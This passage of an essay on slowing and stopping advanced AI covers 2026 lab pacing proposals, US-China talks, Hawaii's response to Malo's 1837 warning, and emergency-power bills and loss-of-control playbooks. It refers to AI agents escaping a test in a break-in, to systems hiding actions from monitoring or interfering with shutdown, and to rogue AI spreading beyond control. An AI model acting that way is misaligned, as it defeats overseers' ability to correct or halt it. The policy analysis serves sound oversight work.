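People building AI have described a situation much like the one in these models. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that capabilities might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. One signatory commented that this would work only if done internationally.

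The letter is good evidence that many insiders believe the warning and see the difficulty of coordinating as the obstacle to slowing down. But its signers asked for the means to slow down later, and the letter did not commit any company to doing so.

In September the head of Anthropic went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang,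 whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for advanced AI, had come out against slowing down. Parekh writes that Washington and Beijing declined to take up the call.

Within a day, the leaders of four of the main competitors had said they wanted to slow down. This left open who would slow down, by how much, and how the others would know. Their statements also don't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, and so have reason to call for a slowdown. The two games differ in what a company would do once it was sure its rivals had stopped, and no company has yet been in that position.

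Amodei (2026) announced more concrete steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and some measures that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The principles include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

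Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. No safety incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

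Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. The delay probably made little difference to when dangerous AI will arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Using its model, the group estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

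Waiting periods would do more. Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of figures in the table are not independent.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
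|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. In his September essay, Amodei hoped pacing might gain an extra year or two. These estimates suggest his specific proposals would gain a few months at most.

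Lifland thinks even two years would not be enough. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

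Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Two of his reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that he believes companies can build it safely. The first resembles Tan's saviour premium, since anyone who expects a rival's AI to be worse than their own has an extra reason to stay ahead. The second makes a disaster seem less likely, which also weakens the case for waiting. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

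Even so, Amodei slowed part of Anthropic's work without waiting for anyone else. The simplest version of Tan's model does not predict this, but Tan allows for a leader that is confident its rival cannot deploy soon. Such a leader can be careful, and even a short lead gives it time for a short delay.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to a December report by Axios, *AI leaders beg*. He meant that an established company was asking for rules to protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because a company near the front gains if the law holds back those behind it. Stalin also suspected Churchill's motives when Churchill warned him, though the warning was correct. A company can answer the charge by giving something up itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run, but setting back real progress by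 a few days is unlikely to persuade anyone already suspicious.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They proposed to measure this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Less than a week later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

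These two companies have therefore moved a little closer to acting together. They have published comparable figures and begun to argue about the right measure, which they would have to settle to agree on pace. They have not agreed on a limit or on what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

### Talks between the United States and China

If only American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have a chance to catch up. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If years of slower progress are needed, as Lifland believes, the American and Chinese governments would have to agree to slow down.

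After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that this did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

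None of this limits how quickly either country develops AI. Both could keep humans involved in every military decision and still race to build superintelligence. The incident channel may do more to encourage restraint. If each government learned promptly about the other's accidents, both might come to see the danger as greater, and each would know that the other had seen the same evidence. In an assurance game, that would make it easier to wait.

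The public statements could help in the same way if they persuade each side that the other is also worried about losing control. But they are easy to make, and a government that meant to race would have good reason to make them too. If either president slowed his country's companies because of what the other said in Shenzhen, he would still need a way to check that the other had done the same.

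## Seeing the threat without the means to stop it

People can believe a warning, agree on a response and still be too weak to stop the threat. The Hawaiian kingdom is a good test of this because David Malo's warning reached its rulers, and they were acting on it within a year. They still lost the country 55 years later.

### What Malo wrote

Malo was born in 1793, grew up under the old system of religious prohibitions, and graduated with the first class of a seminary on Maui, according to Punahou Bulletin's *David (Davida) Malo*. His letter of 18 August 1837 answered a request for advice from Kīnaʻu, a chief who governed alongside the king, and her husband, the governor of Oʻahu. The month before, a British naval captain had arrived and spent two days listening to foreign residents' complaints about the chiefs before he went to see Kīnaʻu, according to a Hawaiian account in University of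 Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Account of Captain Belcher’s Proceedings*.

Malo wrote that when a big wave comes in, large fish that nobody has seen before arrive from the deep and eat the small fish of the shallows. Ships had now come to Hawaii from powerful countries, whose people knew that Hawaiians were few and their land small. Large countries had taken over small ones throughout the world, so he concluded that "they will eat us up". Malo did not need to know any government's plans to reason this way, so he could be right about the general course of events without naming a country or a date.

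He asked only that Kīnaʻu and her husband meet often with all the chiefs, "without laziness", and look for whatever would benefit the kingdom. He warned them not to think the times were like the ancient times, but left them to work out a defence.

The Hawaiian newspaper Ka Leo o ka Lahui later credited Malo with a more specific prophecy, that the missionaries' children and grandchildren would rebel. But its article, *David Malo and a prediction, 1894*, appeared the year after the monarchy fell, so it is weak evidence of what he foresaw.

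### How the chiefs responded

The chiefs needed little persuading. According to Images of Old Hawaiʻi, 15 of them, including King Kamehameha III, had asked an American missionary board for skilled teachers some months before Malo wrote. In 1838 they hired William Richards, an American missionary who had to resign from his mission to take the job. He taught them political economy and government for two hours a day.

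*Learning Western Governance* (Young 2017) reproduces Richards's report on his first year. Whenever Richards pointed out a fault in the existing system, the kingdom's chiefs pressed him to say how they could improve it, and he often found that harder. He was less afraid that the chiefs would reject a wise policy than that nobody had the skill to devise one.

In 1839 the king issued a Declaration of Rights, which Malo helped to draft, giving commoners and chiefs equal rights and protecting their property. A constitution followed in 1840, with an elected house of representatives and a supreme court. Some chiefs objected that they would gradually sink to the level of commoners. The king used treasury money to pay those on his privy council. Punahou Bulletin quotes the historian Samuel Kamakau, who thought the laws passed only because the most stubborn of the old chiefs had died.

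The reforms were partly meant to win the respect of Western governments, which were readier to respect a country that governed itself by written law. That respect mattered because a single warship could threaten the kingdom. In July 1839 a French captain gave the kingdom three days to satisfy his demands or face attack. In 1842 the king secretly sent three envoys abroad to seek recognition. *Hawaiʻi becomes a Nation* credits the idea to George Simpson of the Hudson's Bay Company, a British trading firm, who also offered a loan of £10,000. While the envoys were away, a British captain seized the islands, and his admiral gave them back five months later. In November 1843 Britain and France recognised Hawaii's independence and promised each other not to take possession of it. The United States, which had also recognised the kingdom, did not join that promise.

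### How the kingdom grew weaker

Disease had been killing Hawaiians since the first European ships arrived in 1778. *Epidemics and Culture in Hawaiʻi, 1778–1840* (Archer, 2015) puts the population then at half a million, while the Office of Hawaiian Affairs' *Estimated Population of the Hawaiian Islands 1778 1896* puts it at 300,000. By 1853 the Native Hawaiian population had fallen to about 71,000, down 86 per cent from the higher estimate and 76 per cent from the lower.

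| Year | Total population | Native Hawaiians | Native share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1836 | 107,954 | No separate figure | – |
| 1853 | 73,138 | 71,019 | 97% |
| 1872 | 56,897 | 51,531 | 91% |
| 1884 | 80,578 | 44,232 | 55% |
| 1890 | 89,990 | 40,622 | 45% |
| 1896 | 109,020 | 39,504 | 36% |

Archer argues that disease was one of the main causes of colonialism in Hawaii. Disease left fewer people to farm, fight and hold office, and even the royal family could not replace itself. The seven monarchs who followed Kamehameha I had one surviving child between them. Much of the population loss came before Malo's letter, and no government of the time could have cured most of the diseases that caused the rest.

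The kingdom had more choice about land and officials. According to Punahou Bulletin's *Aftermath*, Malo wanted to ban land sales to foreigners for ten years so that Hawaiians could first learn how private ownership worked. In 1845 people on all the islands signed petitions asking the king to stop selling land to foreigners and to dismiss his foreign officials. But Richards had taught the chiefs that private ownership made countries prosper. A commission began settling land claims that year, and the government later divided the land among the king, the state, the chiefs and the commoners. From 1850 foreigners could buy it outright.

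The foreign officials stayed too. *A Cultural History of Three Traditional Hawaiian Sites* records that all but one member of the first cabinet were Euro-Americans with interests in Hawaii. The king had reason to employ them, because foreign consuls argued in terms of Western law and few Hawaiians had yet studied it. The petitioners could see that such men might not put the kingdom first. Both concerns were sound, but the kingdom had too few trained people of its own to address them both.

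### The sugar treaty

In 1875 King Kalākaua obtained a treaty that let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free. The treaty made the sugar industry rich, but La Croix and Grandy (1997) argue in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade* that its normal operation steadily weakened Hawaii's bargaining position.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose losing the treaty would do the kingdom 5 units of harm in the early years, when planters could still turn to other crops, but 40 once they had put most of their land and money into sugar. Suppose also that giving up a harbour would do 20 units of harm. If the Americans demand the harbour in return for renewing the treaty, the kingdom should refuse at first and agree later. It knows what the harbour is worth both times, but refusing has become more harmful. The planters will want to give way even sooner than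 the king, because they would suffer most of the harm from losing the treaty and little from losing the harbour.

Events followed a similar course. The treaty's first term ended in 1883, and the United States held out for better terms. According to *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894* (Castle, 1999), sugar interests pressed Kalākaua to give the Americans exclusive control of Pearl Harbor for as long as the treaty lasted, and he did so in 1887.

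In 1890 Congress passed the McKinley Tariff, which let in other countries' sugar duty-free, as Hawaii's already was, and paid American growers a subsidy. Hawaii fell into depression almost at once, and by the summer of 1892 its sugar sold for less than it cost to produce. Many planters who had opposed annexation now wanted it so that they would receive the subsidy too.

La Croix and Grandy call the American conduct opportunistic. Castle replies that Hawaii hardly figured in the tariff debate, which was about voters' cost of living and markets in Latin America. If Castle is right, Congress damaged Hawaii without meaning any harm, much as the engineer in Hawking's example floods the anthill. The kingdom was equally exposed either way, because it had one main customer and no say in that customer's laws.

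In 1891 the American secretary of state, James Blaine, offered Hawaii the same subsidy. In return he wanted a permanent naval station at Pearl Harbor, notice before Hawaii made a treaty with any other country, and the right to land troops to restore order. Queen Liliʻuokalani, who had just succeeded her brother Kalākaua, rejected every term. She understood what accepting would mean for her country's independence, but by refusing she left the planters with no relief except annexation.

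### The revolt of 1887 and the overthrow of 1893

Kalākaua had already lost most of his power. His government had run up large debts, and Andrade writes in *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy* that by 1887 the country was close to class warfare between mostly white business and professional leaders and the king and his mostly native supporters. The business leaders, backed by an armed militia, made him accept a new constitution that left him little more than a figurehead. It gave the vote to foreign residents, but its property and literacy tests excluded most Asians and many poorer Hawaiians.

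In January 1893 Liliʻuokalani prepared a constitution that would have restored some of the crown's powers. She put it aside when her ministers objected, but a committee of 13 men, seven of them foreign subjects, used it as their reason to depose her. On 16 January they asked the American minister in Honolulu, John Stevens, to send troops for their protection. Stevens had been urging Washington to annex the islands since at least the previous November.

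In *Message Regarding Hawaiian Annexation*, President Grover Cleveland told Congress what happened next. The committee lost its nerve and asked Stevens to wait until morning, but he refused. More than 160 armed men came ashore from the USS *Boston* with two pieces of artillery. The next day the committee proclaimed a new government while the men stood 76 yards away, and Stevens recognised it within the hour. The queen still held the palace, the barracks and the police station, with at least 500 armed men and several pieces of artillery.

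Cleveland concluded that the queen would easily have defeated the committee on its own. He was arguing against annexation, so he had a reason to play down the committee's strength when he wrote that it had "neither a man nor a gun". Other accounts give it about 200 militiamen, but the queen's forces would still have outnumbered them by more than two to one.

Queen Liliʻuokalani gave up her authority under protest, to "the superior force of the United States", until the US government could review what its minister had done. This was a reasonable gamble, since Britain had undone its own captain's seizure of the islands in 1843. It nearly worked. President Grover Cleveland offered to help restore her if she would pardon the men who had deposed her, but she hesitated, and the new government refused to restore her. Cleveland left the matter to Congress. In January 1895 several hundred well-armed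 Hawaiians rose against the new government and failed. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, under President William McKinley.

### Would more belief or more unity have saved it?

Taking the warnings more seriously would probably have changed little. The leading chiefs were already looking for help when Malo wrote, and by 1893 the queen understood what annexationists wanted. Greater alarm in 1845 might have stopped the land sales, but it would not have cured the sick or given the kingdom a navy.

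The role of unity is harder to judge. If the planters and merchants had stood by the queen, nobody in Honolulu would have asked for American troops, and the monarchy would probably have survived that January. This supports the view that internal division mattered as much as military weakness. But in a coordination failure, all the parties are threatened and would gain by acting together, whereas the planters expected to gain from annexation. They were more like the officials whom Qin paid to undermine their own states, although their inducement was a subsidy in an American tariff law. The queen and others who did stand to lose had the kingdom's whole military force on their side.

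If she had instead commanded another thousand soldiers, they might have deterred the landing party, but the United States could have sent far more troops. It had about 71 million people by the end of the century, roughly 650 for every person in Hawaii. To hold out against a determined American government, the kingdom would have needed an ally willing to fight for it. It had none, since Britain and France had promised only not to take the islands themselves.

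The kingdom therefore fell mainly because it lacked the means to stop the overthrow, though a different American minister could have changed what happened in 1893. Cleveland thought the committee would never have existed without Stevens, the minister at the time. Cleveland himself delayed annexation by several years by refusing it. The kingdom had so little power left that its survival had come to depend on who held office in Washington.

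The response to Malo's warning arguably succeeded for half a century. Britain took New Zealand in 1840 and France made Tahiti a protectorate in 1842, while Hawaii survived several attempts at annexation and kept its own government until 1893. *How Hawai'i Evaded Annexation in 1868* describes one episode in which a Hawaiian representative protested to Washington that an American naval commander was stirring up opposition to the king's government. People who lived out their lives under a Hawaiian monarch benefited from the reforms.

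It is hard to know how much of the delay was due to the reforms, because the great powers also wanted to keep one another out of the islands. The kingdom nearly gave up its independence much earlier. According to a letter in the records of the U.S. State Department, foreigners in Honolulu organised in 1853 to force annexation on Kamehameha III, who grew tired of foreign demands and of plots at home. He opened negotiations to join the United States, but they lapsed after he died in December 1854. Ethiopia and Siam kept their independence under similar pressure, so Hawaii's size and location may have mattered more than how well it responded.

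### Borrowed strength

To stop the threat, the kingdom needed money, people, administrators and allies as well as force, and it had only some of these on terms it could control.

| Kind of capacity | What the kingdom had | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Force | At least 500 armed men in 1893 | The United States could always send more |
| Money | A profitable sugar industry | One main customer, which could change the terms |
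| Population | About 108,000 people in 1836 | Native numbers fell by more than half by 1890 |
| Administration | Written laws, courts and a cabinet | Reliance on foreign officials |
| Outside allies | Recognition by three powers | None had promised to defend it |

One shortage often led to another. With fewer Hawaiians to work in the fields, planters brought in labourers from abroad, and Native Hawaiians became a minority in their own country. The kingdom also lacked administrators and money, so it turned to foreigners, especially Americans. American teachers helped it write laws that won recognition, and American customers paid for its growth. Hancock, in *On the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Monarchy, 1893*, similarly argues that Hawaiians adapted the monarchy partly from European models to protect their independence, but that it also opened the way to capitalist interests.

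This kind of dependence reduces a country's ability to resist in two ways. The stronger party can punish resistance by withdrawing something the weaker one now needs. Some people inside the weaker country also come to depend on good relations with the stronger party for their income, and they may prefer surrender to a quarrel. Both effects can occur even when everyone judges the threat correctly. Liliʻuokalani probably understood American intentions better in 1891 than the chiefs had in 1837, but she was less able to act on what she knew. A society that came to rely on AI for most of its work could be in a similar position.

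One way to tell useful help from dangerous dependence is to ask what would happen if the supplier stopped helping. If Richards had gone home in 1839, the chiefs would have lost a good teacher but kept what he had taught them. When the United States ended Hawaii's advantage in the sugar trade in 1890, Hawaii's economy collapsed.

Malo proposed banning land sales so that Hawaiians could learn from foreigners before relying on them. We can't know whether ten years would have been enough. Refusing the sugar treaty as well would have made the planters less powerful, but the government would have had less money for soldiers, schools and envoys. Annexationists had also been active in 1853 without a sugar treaty to prompt them.

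## What governments could do in an AI emergency

Hawaii's queen understood the threat to her country but lacked the force to resist it. The American and Chinese governments are far stronger, and most of the companies that build advanced AI operate under their laws. If an AI system were slipping out of control, officials in either government would have to notice the problem in time, settle who was in charge, find the legal authority to order a halt, carry out the order, and then repair whatever the halt had disrupted.

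Research on how governments could respond to an AI emergency is new. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) was an early study of how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, including loss of control. It drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. No government has yet had to stop an AI system that was out of control on a large scale, so this research relies on expert judgement, exercises and comparisons with other disasters.

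### Noticing the problem

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that governments and companies do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or which signs would give the best warning. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and few outsiders check the results. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can monitor every copy. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and better tracking of computing resources.

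The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm, so officials could learn of near misses.

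Such deadlines start only when the developer realises that something has happened. OpenAI's security staff cleared the agents' message board in July 2026 without knowing it existed, so no deadline would have started. Outside inspectors might have recognised it. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give licensed evaluators access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. The White House's SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has already told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

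In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how open to be. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards that the government sets and enforces.

### Deciding who is in charge

Once officials have a report, somebody must decide whether it describes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this, and companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate a problem. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* also raises the question of who would declare an international emergency, and who would speak to the public while false messages flooded their feeds. If these questions aren't settled, a correct report could stall as the FBI's did in 2015, when the Democratic National Committee's switchboard sent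 it to a help desk.

American legislators disagree about which department should lead the response to an AI emergency. One House bill would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the act would also bar all other federal officials from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could spend the first days of an emergency disputing which department had authority over it.

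China put AI security incidents in its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The plan's inclusion of AI is weaker evidence that they know how they would stop a model.

Officials can practise responding to an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss possible responses and recommend one. An exercise can reveal a job that everyone assumed someone else was doing, although it cannot show how leaders would behave when a wrong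 decision might cost lives.

### Legal authority to order a halt

The European Union already has legal powers over the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). These powers have two large gaps. A model that Europe bans can still run in America, where most of the leading developers are. The EU's AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. Parekh adds that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. The Commission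 may soon test its powers, because it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

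The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so Lieu and Moran could introduce the bill two days after the disclosure. But it is poorly suited to that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, whereas the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The government's lawyers might argue that a test ends once the agents leave it, but they would have to win that argument during the emergency.

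Hugging Face did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive supported consequences for such attacks and said companies should be required to report them publicly, but warned against a kill switch, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any harm occurred and restrict training and internal use as well as products on sale. But the Secretary of Commerce would need to find an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Officials would have power over few of the many small incidents they heard about.

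In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill used similar thresholds but would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought this would make dangerous models harder to stop. They also objected that evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, saying the wording was "not precise enough".

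| US proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Appeal to the Secretary and the courts, but the order applies meanwhile |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days; hearing and court review |
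| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of very large harm | The government must prove its case first |

State AI laws give officials more information about AI developers than control over their systems. A California Assembly analysis describes Senate Bill 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and is much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws and bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts also emphasize making developers write and publish safety frameworks. A published framework may help officials judge whether a company is behaving recklessly, but it does not give them the power to shut down the company's systems.

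Federal legislation has moved slowly. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to make AI companies legally responsible for taking care and to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Early in 2025, RAND asked 24 American experts about ways to prevent AI catastrophes. The experts doubted most of the legal and policy measures and thought federal action unlikely in the near term (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*).

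That survey predates the incidents of 2026, and the proposals have since become stronger. By 4 December Congress had three serious bills before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the administration has more influence over releases than the law gives it, though it is unclear how much of that influence it could enforce if a company refused to cooperate.

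### The case against emergency powers

A government that can shut down a model in an emergency can threaten to do so at other times. It might punish a company for criticising the president, or for a chatbot whose answers he disliked. The Kill Switch Act could allow this. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that pursues, outside testing, any goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover many ordinary malfunctions. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders.

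The FRONTIER Act has better protection against abuse. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, send it to Congress, and justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one. Anthropic's draft would go further by making the government convince a judge first. That requirement is the best argument for the draft, but it is also what critics object to, because safeguards against dishonest officials also slow down honest ones. A law could reduce this conflict by letting officials act at once but only briefly, and requiring stronger evidence to continue. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which expire after 45 days, work roughly like this.

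Emergency laws could also favour the companies that are already ahead. Large companies can afford lawyers, audits and licences more easily than new ones, and a company gains customers when the government suspends its rival. Large companies may also shape the rules. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic for proposing a test that courts could enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

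Exempting small companies reduces this problem but can leave dangerous models uncovered. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies that had earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, so it would not cover a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers. The FRONTIER Act instead puts the heaviest routine duties on the largest developers but allows emergency orders against anyone who trains a model above a certain size. That seems better, because a company with few resources may struggle to afford regular audits but still have a dangerous model.

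Fines may not deter the largest companies either. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, which averages about $9 million a day. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, so continuing would at most roughly double these companies' daily spending. A company that thought it was about to win the race might pay the fine. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which executives may take more seriously.

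### Stopping a model at different stages

Legal authority is most useful when officials know whom to give an order to. A company trains its largest models in a few big data centres, so during training the government may need only one company to comply. Later, the model may run in many places, and someone may have copied its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

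| Where the model is | Who must act | Main cost of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| In training at a known data centre | The developer or the data centre's owner | Lost training time |
| In use through the developer's own service | The developer and its cloud providers | Disruption to customers |
| Copied by many people or organisations | Everyone who holds a copy | A long search that may never be complete |
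| Running outside anyone's control in many countries | Many governments and operators of networks and power supplies | Severe damage to essential services |

Suppose each organisation running a model has a 99 per cent chance of fully carrying out a shutdown order, independently of the others. If only the developer runs it, the order has a 99 per cent chance of success. If 100 organisations do, the chance that all of them comply is about 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost zero. Recalling 99 per cent of faulty cars would be a very good result, but shutting down 99 per cent of a model's copies might achieve little if it could spread again from one that remained.

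Stix and colleagues designed their "playbook" for loss of control mainly to keep AI systems in positions where people can still stop them. They think researchers know too little about models' capabilities and tendencies to rely on measuring them, so they focus on what people can decide: where to use a system, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a hospital might let an AI system read test results and flag urgent ones without letting it change prescriptions or connect to the internet.

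They expect commercial and military competition to push the other way. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability for either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction to cause loss of control. They think a threat would then be very likely to appear sooner or later, even if researchers had solved misalignment, because no one can rule out every malfunction. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities. They recommend broad emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, along with strict testing, monitoring and limits on use.

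*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes what such plans might contain. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as automated systems interacting too quickly for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately undermines its operators. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that can be reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Against an adversarial system, officials would escalate carefully and check the effect of each step. He proposes three classes of response, matched to the severity of the incident.

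| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic shutdown switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; limits on computing and national networks | Cutting off networks and computing, with help from other countries |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic damage |

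Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, while the escalating measures would need authority at the level of national security. Nobody has tried the scheme as a whole. He leaves detection to other researchers and does not address international politics, although shutting down networks in one country would harm others. He also counts as accidents cases where a society has become too dependent on AI to agree to turn it off. A circuit-breaker would be less useful in those cases, because resetting it quickly would restore the dependence and leaving it tripped would be ruinous.

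### Extreme options

If an AI system had already spread across the world, the remaining options would be much worse. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that a country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. The country could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics, try to shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

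Vermeer found none of the three options reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). Each had very uncertain effects, would be extremely hard to carry out, and could cause catastrophic damage. The study was preliminary and covered only these options, so it does not prove that nothing would work, but it does count against any plan that treats a global shutdown as a dependable last resort. A government might be able to stop a training run with a court order but have no acceptable way to stop the same model after it had spread.

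### Recovery

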